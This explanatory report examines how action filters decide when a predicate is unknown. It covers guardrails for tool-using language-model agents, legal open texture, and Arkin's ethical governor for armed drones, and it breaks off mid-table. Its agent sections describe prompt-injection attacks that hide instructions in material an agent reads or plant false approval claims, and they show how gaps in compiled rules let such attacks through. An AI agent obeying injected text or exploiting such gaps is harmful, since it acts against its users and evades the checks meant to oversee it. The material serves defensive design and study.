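# Fail-Open and Fail-Closed Defaults When an Action Filter Cannot Classify a Situation

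## What it means for an action filter to be undecided

An action filter is a component that checks each action a machine proposes against a set of rules and can block the action before the machine carries it out. Software engineers place such filters between a language model and the tools it operates, such as email, a payment system or a booking database. Roboticists have also proposed them for weapons, as an "ethical governor" that would stop a weapon from firing when the law of war forbids it. In both settings, the rules test conditions called predicates, such as "this document is confidential" or "this person is a combatant". When the filter cannot establish whether a predicate is true or false, the predicate's value is unknown. If the verdict depends on that value, the filter is undecided.

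Even when the filter is undecided, the machine will either act or not act, so a designer has to choose in advance which happens. A fail-open filter lets the action proceed, while a fail-closed filter blocks it, which engineers also call deny by default. Either choice will sometimes be wrong. A false block stops an action that the rules, correctly applied, permit, and a false allowance lets through one that they forbid. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on security rules for AI agents that use tools, uses the statistical terms, counting false blocks as false positives and false allowances as false negatives.

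A filter can make both errors without being undecided. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four small filters, called gates, built for an AI agent that handles bookings at a simulated airline. Each gate reads the database and returns only "allow" or "reject". One gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another had a precision of 5%, so nearly all its blocks were wrong.

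An undecided filter is running but cannot determine whether a predicate holds, whereas an out-of-service filter has crashed or cannot be reached and returns no answers at all. Designers can treat the two situations differently. The gates that Reddy and colleagues built let a call through when a gate's own code raises an error, so that bugs do not add false blocks, but that choice does not settle what a working filter should do when it is undecided.

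### One email, from proposal to verdict

For example, an office assistant program built on a language model might be able to email documents for a company's staff. Its only rule is to block an email if the document is confidential (C) and the recipient is outside the company (O), unless the document's owner has approved (A). The rule blocks when C and O are true and A is false.

An employee tells the assistant to send the spring price list to a buyer at another firm. The model produces a structured call that names the email tool, the buyer's address and the file. This call is the proposal. The filter intercepts it before it reaches the tool, so the email has not been sent yet.

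Next the filter collects evidence by reading the file's label in the document store, comparing the address with the staff directory and searching the log of approvals. This evidence must exclude the model's own text. Otherwise a sentence claiming that the owner had agreed would be enough to get the price list out, and an outsider could plant that sentence in a message the assistant reads. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that treats the model's call as untrusted data and draws its facts from the backend records and a journal of earlier events. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and what the user types.

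C is true because the label reads "Confidential", O is true because the address belongs to another firm, and A is false because the log contains no approval. These values meet the rule's condition, so the verdict is "block" and the email tool never runs. In the system that Sankar and colleagues tested, a block can include the failed rule and a hint, such as to ask for the missing confirmation. If the price list's owner then approves, the assistant can propose the same email again and the filter will let it pass.

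The rule in this example is a prohibition, which blocks an action while its condition holds. A company could write the same policy as a precondition, which blocks an action until its condition is shown to hold. No document would then leave the company until someone had shown that it is not confidential or that its owner has approved. The two versions give the same verdicts when every predicate has a known value, but they can give different ones when a value is unknown.

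Suppose the price list has no label. Carelessly written code might search for the word "Confidential", not find it, and set C to false. The prohibition would then not apply, and the email would go out just because the label was missing. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating missing or malformed data as an error, which their filter keeps distinct from "false". Their filter is fail-closed because it admits an action only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable rule forbids it, and every relevant part of the evaluation runs without error.

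A missing label does not always matter, though. If the recipient is a colleague, O is false and the rule cannot block the email, whatever the label would have been. We can use three-valued logic, which adds "unknown" to "true" and "false", to determine when an unknown predicate leaves the verdict undecided and when it has no effect.

### Four sources of an unknown

The simplest reason a filter is undecided is a missing label, where the fact exists but the filter does not have it. The owner may have forgotten to label the file, or the file may have come from an older system that had no labels.

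A filter can also be undecided because its evidence is weak. The company might run a classifier, a program trained on past documents, over every unlabelled file, and the classifier might give the price list a 60% probability of being confidential. If its scores are well calibrated, about six in ten documents with that score are confidential. The filter then has some information, but not enough to decide.

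Now suppose the document is a draft announcement. Half its paragraphs are already on the company's website, and the rest will appear on Thursday. The filter has the full text and the publication schedule. Two sensible employees could still disagree about whether the draft is "confidential" without either being wrong about any fact. Ordinary terms like this one have open texture, which means that it is unsettled whether they apply to some cases even when all the facts are known.

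The remaining source is a case that the rule's terms were not written to cover. Suppose the recipient is a software agent that a supplier built and operates, but that runs on the company's servers and has an address at the company's domain. Whoever wrote the rule assumed that recipients were people with one employer each, whose employer, server and address were either all inside the company or all outside it. This agent's operator is outside while its server and address are inside, so "outside the company" has no agreed meaning. Worse, the filter may not mark O as unknown. If it checks the address, it finds the company's domain, sets O to false and lets the email go out.

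Such cases occur in practice. Sankar and colleagues ran their filter on DTap, a benchmark of attacks against agents. Of the calls it stopped during attacks, it stopped 13% because they used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Yu and colleagues, who automatically compile written policies into rules, extended their compiler's vocabulary when they moved from a banking test suite to three others.

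### Open texture

The term "open texture" comes from Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher and member of the Vienna Circle, who introduced it in a 1945 paper on whether observation can ever conclusively verify a statement. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define it precisely in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that nothing in the established use of P or in the non-linguistic facts determines whether P holds of *a*. In one of Waismann's examples, a creature looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. In another, a metal passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Further tests would reveal more about the creature or the metal, but not whether to keep calling it a "cat" or "gold", because nothing in how speakers have used those words so far covers the case.

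Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a sharper definition can remove or at least reduce. In an example from Shapiro and Roberts, people could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. No definition can eliminate open texture, because nobody knows beforehand which cases the definition will fail to settle. Speakers had no such trouble with the word "mother" until medicine allowed one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child. They can easily handle such a case once it arises by ruling on it, letting the word take on two senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother", but some openness to unforeseen cases remains.

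The best-known legal example is from Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers a car, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes share only some of a car's features. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. He argued that deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra, so whoever classifies it "must make a decision which is not dictated to him".

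Hart took up Waismann's term in his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. Its chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* traces the problem to two limits on people who write rules. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the combinations they failed to foresee. The people who banned cars from the park had chosen quiet over drivers' convenience, but they had never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of electric toy cars. A ruling on the toy car therefore settles part of what the ban is for, as well as applying it.

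Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, notes that scholars have wondered whether Waismann's gigantic cat and Hart's roller skates were meant to show the same thing. He places them on one continuum, from borderline cases that anyone could predict to novelties that nobody could. The half-public draft lies near the roller skates, and the supplier's software agent lies nearer the cat. A company can foresee problems with drafts and write a clause about them, but it cannot do this for a case nobody has thought of.

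The legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that even a rule's core cases were settled. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking about the rule's purpose. The office assistant can meet the same problem when it tries to email the price list to the company's outside lawyers. C and O are true, A is false, and the filter blocks the email without any sign of doubt. Whether that is a false block depends on whether "rightly applied" means according to the rule's words or according to its purpose. A filter that tests only the words will treat such a case as settled.

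### What more evidence can settle

More evidence can resolve a missing fact or a weak score. The owner can supply the label, and a closer reading of the file may move the 60% towards 0 or 100. This can be slow, and sometimes impossible because the owner has left the company, but an answer exists. The distinction is less clear where the label is what makes a document confidential. An unlabelled file then has no hidden status, and the owner who labels it is making a decision. For the half-public draft, the filter could have every version of the text and still be unable to classify it. Someone with authority over the rule has to decide whether a partly published draft counts as confidential, and whether a supplier's agent on the company's servers counts as outside.

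A probability score can hide this difference. Suppose employees labelled the classifier's training documents and split six to four over half-public drafts. A well-trained classifier will then give a new half-public draft 60%, the same score as the price list. Reading more of the price list should change its score, but the draft's score may stay at 60% however much the classifier reads, because it reflects the employees' disagreement about what a word means.

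Some experimental evidence suggests that facts cannot stand in for rules. *ToolGuardian* tested a language model as the filter, giving it the same structured facts with and without explicit written rules. Without the rules, its accuracy fell from 100% to 75%, with four wrong blocks and one wrong allowance. The test had only 20 scenarios, so the size of the drop means little. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) uses a much larger set of 37,286 moderation decisions from the forum r/AskReddit and measures how many the rules leave ambiguous at three levels of detail. With only the rules' titles, 18.2% were ambiguous. Adding descriptions reduced this to 8.8%, and a further layer of detail reduced it to 7.4%. More detailed rules therefore resolved more than half of the measured ambiguity, mostly at the first step, but some remained even though the forum's moderators had refined the rules for over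 a decade.

Designers can also settle an open-textured word's meaning ahead of time by replacing it with a measurement. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for hospital coordination that does this for "hemodynamic instability", roughly a circulation too unsteady to rely on. The filter first checks measurable stand-ins with limits that each hospital sets, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. This removes the penumbra, but it has a drawback that Hart had already identified: a rule-writer who fixes a word's meaning decides future cases without knowing their details. For example, a patient whose pressure is 66 mmHg and falling would count as stable by that test alone.

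Lawyers also use canons of interpretation, which are general maxims for reading unclear rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries prompts modelled on these canons and a procedure for rewriting rules to make them less ambiguous, and reports initial promise for both. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* gives reason to expect limits, because canons are themselves rules stated in general words and so can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it.

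### Deny, act on a threshold, or escalate

A designer has three main responses to an unknown, whatever its source. The filter can deny the action, so that the unlabelled price list stays where it is. It can apply a confidence threshold, the estimated probability at which it treats a predicate as settled. A score of 60% for "confidential" stops the email to the buyer if the threshold is 50%, but leaves the predicate undecided if the threshold is 90%. Or the filter can escalate the undecided email to a human, who can approve or refuse it, perhaps after a search for more evidence. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime for tool-using agents that includes escalation among its verdicts, mapping every proposed call to allow, prompt or deny. The responses can also be combined, as in the design by Wu and colleagues, where a proposed action goes back for revision or on to a member of staff if a reading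 of a patient's notes falls short of the threshold.

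## Doubt about targets: the ethical governor and the law of war

The law of war permits attacks on combatants and military objects, but not on civilians or civilian objects. A soldier or an armed robot may be unable to tell whether a person is a combatant. The "ethical governor" is an early and detailed attempt to specify what the robot should do in that situation. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues developed it in a project for the US Army Research Office and built a prototype in a robot simulator. Their design includes a confidence threshold for identifying targets, so it appears to be fail-closed, although its treatment of other unknowns is less clear.

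### From a sensor reading to permission to fire

The governor sits between the control software and the weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, compare it to James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the machine running within safe bounds. When the software proposes to fire, the governor either lets the proposal through or replaces it with a permissible action, which may be to do nothing.

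The robot's perception system first has to give each possible target a class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and a number λ (lambda) that measures how certain the classification is. Whoever prepares the mission sets a threshold τ (tau) for each relevant class before the robot leaves. If τ is 0.9 for combatants, a figure that the robot classes as a combatant with λ = 0.85 is not a legitimate target.

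Next, an evidence generator produces logical assertions from the perception data, the proposed action, the geographical limits of the mission and any intelligence from outside sources. Typical assertions are that the target is "discriminated" (identified well enough), that it lies inside the area where the mission allows attacks, or that it is close to a medical facility. The generator posts them to a shared store called a blackboard and recomputes them each time the control software proposes an action. An assertion is either present or absent, so later steps treat a target that barely passed the threshold the same as one that passed easily.

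The governor then compares the assertions with its constraints. Some are prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, a military force's own orders about when it may or must use force. Others are obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement and name the targets that this mission requires the robot to attack. A component called the constraint interpreter works through them in a fixed order:

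1. The robot must have authorisation to use lethal force, there must be a military necessity, and a human must have accepted responsibility.
2. The target must be sufficiently discriminated.
3. Every active prohibition must be false.
4. At least one active obligation must be true.
5. There must be a weapon and a release position that keep the expected collateral damage acceptable, given how important the target is.

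The robot fires only if all five conditions hold. The second and fourth are preconditions.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a system should need an obligation to use force, even when no prohibition applies, because someone has to answer for each use of force. In their design, the operator reads every obligation before the mission and ticks a box to accept it. The system therefore does not attack unless an accepted obligation covers the attack, even if the law would allow it.

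The fallback action depends on which condition fails. If a prohibition is true, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the gate in front of the weapons. The governor also notifies the operator and reports the violated constraint to the planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot requests that friendly forces take the target prisoner. If no obligation is true, the robot continues its mission.

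If a target is insufficiently discriminated, the robot skips the remaining checks, reports its status and restarts the loop without firing. The published algorithm has no special branch for this case. Arkin and colleagues suggest that the robot could meanwhile use tactics that raise its certainty. Their summary of the design does not specify the tactics, but a drone might fly lower or look from another angle. If λ then rises above τ, the target becomes eligible and the robot runs the other checks.

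### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group demonstrated the prototype with a simulated drone that carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The drone flies a set route and is authorised to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two "kill zones". For the demonstration, the control software proposes an attack on every enemy target it identifies, so that the governor has attacks to restrain.

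In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. This re-enacts a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The evidence generator records that the target is discriminated, lies in a kill zone, is a gathering of soldiers and is near a cultural landmark. One of the governor's prohibitions is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". Both terms are true, so the prohibition applies and the governor suppresses the attack.

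In the other scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to its west, an apartment building to its north and a taxi to its south. No prohibition rules out an attack altogether, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor has to find an acceptable way to attack. Its invented weapon data give a Hellfire a 20% chance of neutralising a small convoy and a GBU-12 a 90% chance, but the GBU-12 also endangers civilians over a much larger area. The governor rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, which a prohibition protects, or the heavily populated apartment building. It finds a position for the GBU-12 that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It permits the attack because, under the designers' table for the test, the target is important enough to justify limited collateral damage.

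These scenarios show that the governor can apply its constraints when it has the relevant facts, but they provide little evidence about how it behaves when information is uncertain or missing. In both, the drone has already identified its target and the system has the locations of the cemetery and the hospital, so neither scenario tests a target below τ or a missing fact. We have to infer the governor's behaviour in those cases from its design.

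### What happens when an assertion is missing

Suppose we run the funeral scenario again, but the cemetery is missing from the drone's maps and its sensors do not recognise the graves. The drone still identifies the soldiers with λ above τ. The blackboard holds the assertions that the target is discriminated, lies in a kill zone and is a gathering of soldiers, but nothing about a landmark.

Arkin's group explains that the interpreter matches the assertions on the blackboard to the terms in each constraint and then evaluates the constraint. The published description does not specify what value a term takes if no assertion matches it. A natural way to program this is the closed-world reading, which treats anything not established as false. It is an inference that the prototype works this way, but if it does, the landmark prohibition becomes "true AND false", which is false, so the prohibition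 does not apply. If the mission obliges the drone to attack gatherings of soldiers, only the collateral damage estimate could still prevent an attack on the funeral, and that estimate cannot account for a cemetery the system does not know about.

Arkin and colleagues use the phrase "closed world assumption" in a different sense, to mean that people can know and perhaps inspect everything the robot believes, which helps to establish who is responsible for an attack. This meaning does not specify how the interpreter treats a missing assertion.

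On the closed-world reading, the governor treats a missing assertion as false, and the resulting default depends on the predicate's role in the rules. The governor is fail-closed about whether the target is an enemy, because a missing "TargetDiscriminated" blocks the attack. It is also fail-closed about obligations, because an obligation does not count as true if nobody has established its condition. But it is fail-open about cultural landmarks, because the prohibition does not apply when the assertion is missing.

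Even the wording of a single constraint can change the default. One constraint in the demonstration forbids attacks outside the mission's boundaries. A programmer could write it as "TargetOutsideKillZone" or as "NOT TargetWithinKillZone". If the drone has lost track of the target's location and posts neither assertion, the first version lets the attack proceed and the second blocks it.

A wounded enemy presents a similar problem. Arkin and colleagues also built a test mission around video footage in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents who are planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. The governor is supposed to reclassify him as a noncombatant, but it can do so only if the evidence shows that he is wounded. If the sensors miss the wound, he remains a confidently identified combatant, so raising τ would probably not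 save him.

Designers could avoid this by turning the prohibitions into preconditions. The drone would then need a positive assertion that no cultural landmark is nearby before attacking. This would have stopped the attack on the unmapped cemetery, but it requires a recent and complete survey of the area, and without one the drone could hardly attack anything. The governor could also record the landmark predicate as unknown and refer the decision to an operator. This requires a value besides true and false, and a way to detect that nobody has checked for landmarks.

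### Overruling the governor

The governor's designers made its decisions harder for people to change in one direction than in the other. The prohibitions that encode the law of war stay in the robot's long-term memory between missions, and changing them requires "two-key" permission, which means one person cannot do it alone. Rules for a particular mission are in short-term memory, and the operator reviews them before departure.

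Arkin and colleagues propose a similar rule for overriding a refusal to fire. Two people have to send separate coded authorisations, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator first has to read an explanation of each constraint that the attack would violate and tick it off. The system then reports the override to higher authorities. By contrast, a single operator can immediately use the console to stop the robot from firing. A human mistake is therefore more likely to produce a false block than a false allowance.

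They also suggest that it may be wise to remove the power to override a refusal, because then "the system can only err on the side of not firing". This is true only of errors that an operator would introduce by overriding the governor. Even without an override, a robot can still classify a farmer as a combatant with λ above τ, or attack near a cemetery that nobody has mapped.

The override has another weakness if we take the published logic literally. It combines the governor's decision with the operator's signal through an exclusive OR, so the signal reverses whatever the governor decides. Suppose an operator sends the signal to stop an attack and leaves it on. If new evidence then leads the governor to refuse permission, the signal would turn that refusal into permission, unless the software clears the signal or requires the second key. The same paper also describes a stop command that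 sets the permission to false, which avoids this problem.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

The main treaty rules on doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who is in doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object to contribute effectively to military action must presume that it is not. Both rules are fail-closed defaults, and the governor's treatment of a person below τ fits Article 50(1) well.

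The presumption about objects covers only those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a school that might now hold an enemy command post. If observers cannot tell whether a building is a school or a barracks, it is unclear whether the presumption applies.

Both presumptions also depend on someone having a doubt. People planning an attack on the unmapped cemetery would have none, because the question would never occur to them. Article 57 partly fills this gap by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian or specially protected. A commander who never checked the maps could violate that duty without being in doubt. The governor's suggested tactics for raising certainty serve the same purpose, but they start only when λ is below τ, so they would not make the drone search for graves around a target it has already identified.

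A different rule, Article 41, protects wounded and surrendering enemies. It forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. The words "should recognise" mean that poor observation is not always an excuse, though the attacker need not presume that a fallen soldier is wounded. But a governor that treats missing assertions as false does not distinguish between a wound that nobody could have seen and one that its sensors should have detected.

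### How much doubt is enough?

Additional Protocol I does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, few attacks would be lawful, because attackers are rarely certain. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. Critics can reply that this weakens the rule when civilians need it most, since troops who feel threatened are the most likely to mistake a civilian for an enemy.

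The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a different test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person if it is unreasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and available information, that the person is a combatant. The test does not assign a probability to that belief.

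Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold, at which the attacker is "certain enough". The governor implements such a threshold, τ, which can vary between missions and between classes of target but stays fixed once a mission has begun. A reasonable commander might judge the same evidence differently as circumstances change. For example, suppose the robot classes two armed figures as combatants with λ = 0.85. One is walking along an empty road, where a drone could watch him for another hour. The other is running towards a patrol already under fire. With τ at 0.9, the governor blocks an attack on either of them.

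A fixed threshold has the advantage that people choose it before the fighting begins, when they are under less pressure, and investigators can look it up afterwards. But it stays the same however much harm waiting would cause. Whether to use one depends partly on how far we trust judgments that people or machines make during a fight.

The United States has signed Additional Protocol I but has not ratified it, so these articles do not bind it as treaty law. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, as it stood in 2016, denied that customary international law contains any presumption of civilian status. The department argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. That version of the manual still prohibited attacks on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds.

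The department changed this position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. If there is no information about a person, the default is now clearly fail-closed. The revision brought the American rule closer to the treaty, but it did not settle how strong the evidence has to be. If the available information makes it 60% likely that a man is a fighter, one officer might hold that it "indicates" a military objective, while a lawyer applying Article 50(1) might say that the remaining 40% leaves a doubt, so the man counts as a civilian.

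### Orders for weapons and air defence

Rules for particular weapons can set their own defaults. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires a weapon system to complete its attacks within a time frame and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the system cannot do so, it must either end the attack (deny, in this report's terms) or get further input from the operator before continuing (escalate).

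This requirement does not directly address doubt about a target's identity. A drone that finds the wrong person within the permitted hour and area does not trigger it. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not set a number like τ or require the system to treat an unidentified person as a civilian. It leaves those questions to the law of war and the rules of engagement.

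Air defence units handle unknown targets more explicitly. Their commander gives them one of three weapon control orders, each with a different rule for unidentified aircraft.

| Order | Aircraft identified as hostile | Unidentified aircraft | Aircraft identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| Weapons tight | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
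| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | May not fire |

"Weapons free" prohibits a unit from firing at aircraft it has identified as friendly, so the order is fail-open when the unit cannot identify an aircraft. "Weapons tight" is fail-closed because it sets a precondition that the unit must first identify the aircraft as hostile. "Weapons hold" is stricter and prohibits firing even at most hostile aircraft, so identifying the target would not by itself permit the unit to fire.

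The same missile battery can operate under any of these orders. A commander might choose "weapons free" if no friendly or civilian aircraft should be in the area and an attack is likely, and "weapons tight" if airliners are flying there. The choice depends on which aircraft the commander expects and on the harm each mistake would do. The orders do not suspend the law of war, so a unit under "weapons free" still may not shoot at an aircraft that it has reason to think is an airliner.

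A strict order helps only if the crew recognises that it is uncertain. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. In *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2017 collection from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin cites "scenario fulfillment" as a likely contributing factor. This is the tendency, under stress, to fit new information to existing beliefs and neglect whatever contradicts them. "Weapons tight" would have offered little protection, because the crew did not regard the aircraft as unidentified.

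### Can a robot tell when it is unsure?

The main objection to the governor is that it could fail in the same way. Its threshold protects civilians only if the perception system usually classifies people correctly and gives a low λ when it might be wrong. If the system classifies a civilian as a combatant with λ = 0.97, no practical τ will block the attack. Arkin's group acknowledged that it was assuming accurate discrimination and reliable measures of uncertainty, and that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The demonstrations could not test these assumptions because they began with targets that the drone had already identified.

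Arkin replies that robots may eventually discriminate better than human soldiers. In his chapter for UNODA, he expects them to have a broader range of sensors and combine information from more sources before firing. They would also lack the fear and anger that cloud human judgment, and designers could build them to avoid scenario fulfillment. His argument about self-preservation is the most relevant to the choice of default. A soldier who waits to be sure may be killed, but a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when identification is uncertain, even if the army risks losing the machine.

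That is a good reason to make an armed robot more cautious than a soldier when only the robot is at risk. The argument weakens if the robot is protecting people. If it holds fire while an unidentified figure approaches a patrol, a false block endangers the soldiers. Arkin does not rule out using such robots to defend soldiers under attack, so this case is among the uses he has in mind. The argument also does not address confident misclassification, because the robot then has no uncertainty that would make it wait.

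Better sensors would not resolve every unknown either. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian mainly by exclusion, as someone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain similar groups. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A drone could film a villager driving ammunition to a depot far behind the fighting and read the markings on every crate, and lawyers could still disagree about whether the villager is taking a direct part, because the phrase has open texture. λ would therefore have to express uncertainty about a legal judgment as well as about what the camera recorded.

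In 2017, Arkin described ethical autonomy as being in the very early stages of basic research and thought its use in battle was "likely a decade or two away". His central claim is that robots need not be perfect if they violate the law less often than human soldiers do. Testing whether they do would require measuring how often robots and soldiers each attack civilians, and how often each wrongly hold fire, under the same conditions and with the same incomplete information. The two simulated missions did not include such a comparison.

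Matching human performance might also not be enough to win public acceptance. Arkin's project surveyed roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and members of the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 66% of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to technology, so these figures may not represent the wider population.

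## How an unknown predicate changes a rule's result

The office assistant's rule blocks an email if the document is confidential (C) and the recipient is outside the company (O), unless the document's owner has approved (A). As a formula:

Block = C AND O AND NOT A

Under the closed-world reading, a missing label sets C to false. One false term makes the whole condition false, so the unlabelled price list goes out to the buyer at another firm.

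If the price list does have its "Confidential" label but the approvals log is offline, the filter finds no approval and sets A to false. NOT A is then true, so all three terms hold and the filter blocks the email, even if the owner approved it. The same rule therefore fails open when confidentiality is unknown and fails closed when approval is unknown.

### Plain and negated predicates

The two results differ because the rule uses C as it stands but negates A. If a formula consists of AND, OR and NOT, setting a plain predicate to false can only make the formula harder to satisfy, while setting a negated one to false can only make it easier. A satisfied prohibition blocks the action and a satisfied precondition allows it, which gives four cases under the closed-world reading:

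| | Missing predicate is plain | Missing predicate is negated |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition** | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
| **Precondition** | Fail-closed | Fail-open |

The ethical governor's landmark rule is in the top left cell if the governor reads missing assertions as false. Its requirement that the target be discriminated is in the bottom left cell.

Negations are easy to overlook. The word "unless" introduces one, as in the email rule, and a predicate's name can contain one, as "TargetOutsideKillZone" did in the governor's rules.

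The closed-world reading is safe only where the record is complete, and a designer has to judge that for each predicate. If company policy says that an approval counts only once it is in the log, and the filter can read the whole log, then a missing entry means that there is no approval. But a missing label may mean only that the file's owner forgot to add one.

### Turning the prohibition into a precondition

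A designer who wants missing labels to block might try stating when the email may go out instead of when it may not:

Allow = NOT C OR NOT O OR A

This apparent precondition doesn't change the verdict, because the new formula is logically equivalent to the old one and the filter evaluates both with the same values. If the label is missing, C is false, NOT C is true, and the email still goes out.

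What has to change is which facts someone must establish. Let N mean that someone has marked the document as non-confidential, and let I mean that the recipient is in the staff directory. The precondition is then:

Allow = N OR I OR A

If the filter has established nothing, all three predicates are false and the email is not sent. When every fact is known, N is the opposite of C and I is the opposite of O, so this rule gives the same result as the original prohibition. The drawback is that an unlabelled canteen menu cannot go to the caterer until somebody labels it or approves the email.

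### Missing facts in compiled rules

Yu and colleagues built NOMOS to compile written policies into rules, including prohibitions (labelled FORBIDDEN) and preconditions (labelled PRECONDITION). They observe that when a fact is missing, a prohibition silently allows the action, while a precondition blocks it. They therefore made the compiler prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. In their airline test, the precondition that a customer must confirm a change accounted for 61% of the 226 calls the filter blocked.

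The label alone does not always show whether a rule fails open or closed. One rule for an online shop is a prohibition that applies while "user_not_authenticated" is true. The predicate's name contains a negation, so it is true when there is no evidence about the customer's identity, and the rule blocks the action.

An early version of that rule also shows how blocking on missing facts can go wrong. The language model that drafted it applied it to every tool, including the two lookups that establish who the customer is. Those lookups were blocked until the customer was authenticated, but authentication depended on them, so no conversation could have progressed. The compiler now uses a table of which tools can settle each predicate and exempts those tools from the rule. It checks one rule at a time, though, so two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool needed to settle the other's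 predicate.

A precondition can also be too easy to satisfy. In a simulated travel service, the policy allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested. The compiled precondition checked only whether the user had asked for some change. One user's request to send an email satisfied it and let an attacker's calendar event through.

A predicate can read the wrong part of a tool call, for example by looking for an argument called "recipient" when the tool has no such argument. In the airline and shop tests, a rule with this fault would have failed closed, blocking its tool permanently. In the version for AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in material an agent reads, a prohibition with this fault fails open, because its predicate returns false when the argument is absent and the rule never applies.

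AgentDojo's Slack suite simulates a workplace chat system. The compiler attached a rule prohibiting unknown recipients to the tools that post to a channel or change its membership. None of those tools has a "recipient" argument, so the rule had no effect on them. In two other suites, the rule missed the email tool because its argument has the plural name "recipients". Attacks succeeded in 15 of the 105 Slack trials, all through gaps of this kind.

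The repair checks whether the tool accepts any of the argument names that a predicate reads. If it accepts none, the compiler substitutes a broader predicate, which is true if the user did not name the target of the action. This predicate can read channels, users, web addresses and several other kinds of target. After the repair, no attack succeeded in the 105 trials. But when there was no attack, the agent completed 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1% before the repair and 90.5% with no filter.

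Yu and colleagues trace the loss to tasks where the agent must act on something it found by reading. For example, a user might ask it to post a reminder in whichever channel has the most members. Because the user never named the channel, the repaired rule blocks the reminder, just as it would block a message to a channel an attacker had chosen.

After the repair, the filter has established that the user did not name the channel, and the rule forbids posting there. The lost tasks therefore result from a stricter rule, and these figures do not cleanly measure the effect of blocking on unknowns. The loss also depends heavily on the kind of work. Compared with an unfiltered agent, the compiled rules reduced task completion by 5 percentage points in the travel suite and 76 in Slack. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the rule could safely accept other evidence about a target, such as its presence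 in the workspace's own records.

### Kleene's three-valued logic

When a fact is missing, a filter can carry "unknown" through the rule instead of treating the fact as "false". This works only if whatever gathers the evidence records its failures. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that inspects an agent's source code for dangerous capabilities and marks any code it cannot resolve as unknown rather than safe.

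The American logician Stephen Kleene devised the best-known rules for combining such values while studying computations that may never return a result. As Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues (2026), in *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice*, explain, his third value represents a lack of information: the answer has not been determined yet. The order of P and Q does not matter in his tables, so six rows cover every combination:

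| P | Q | P AND Q | P OR Q |
|---|---|---|---|
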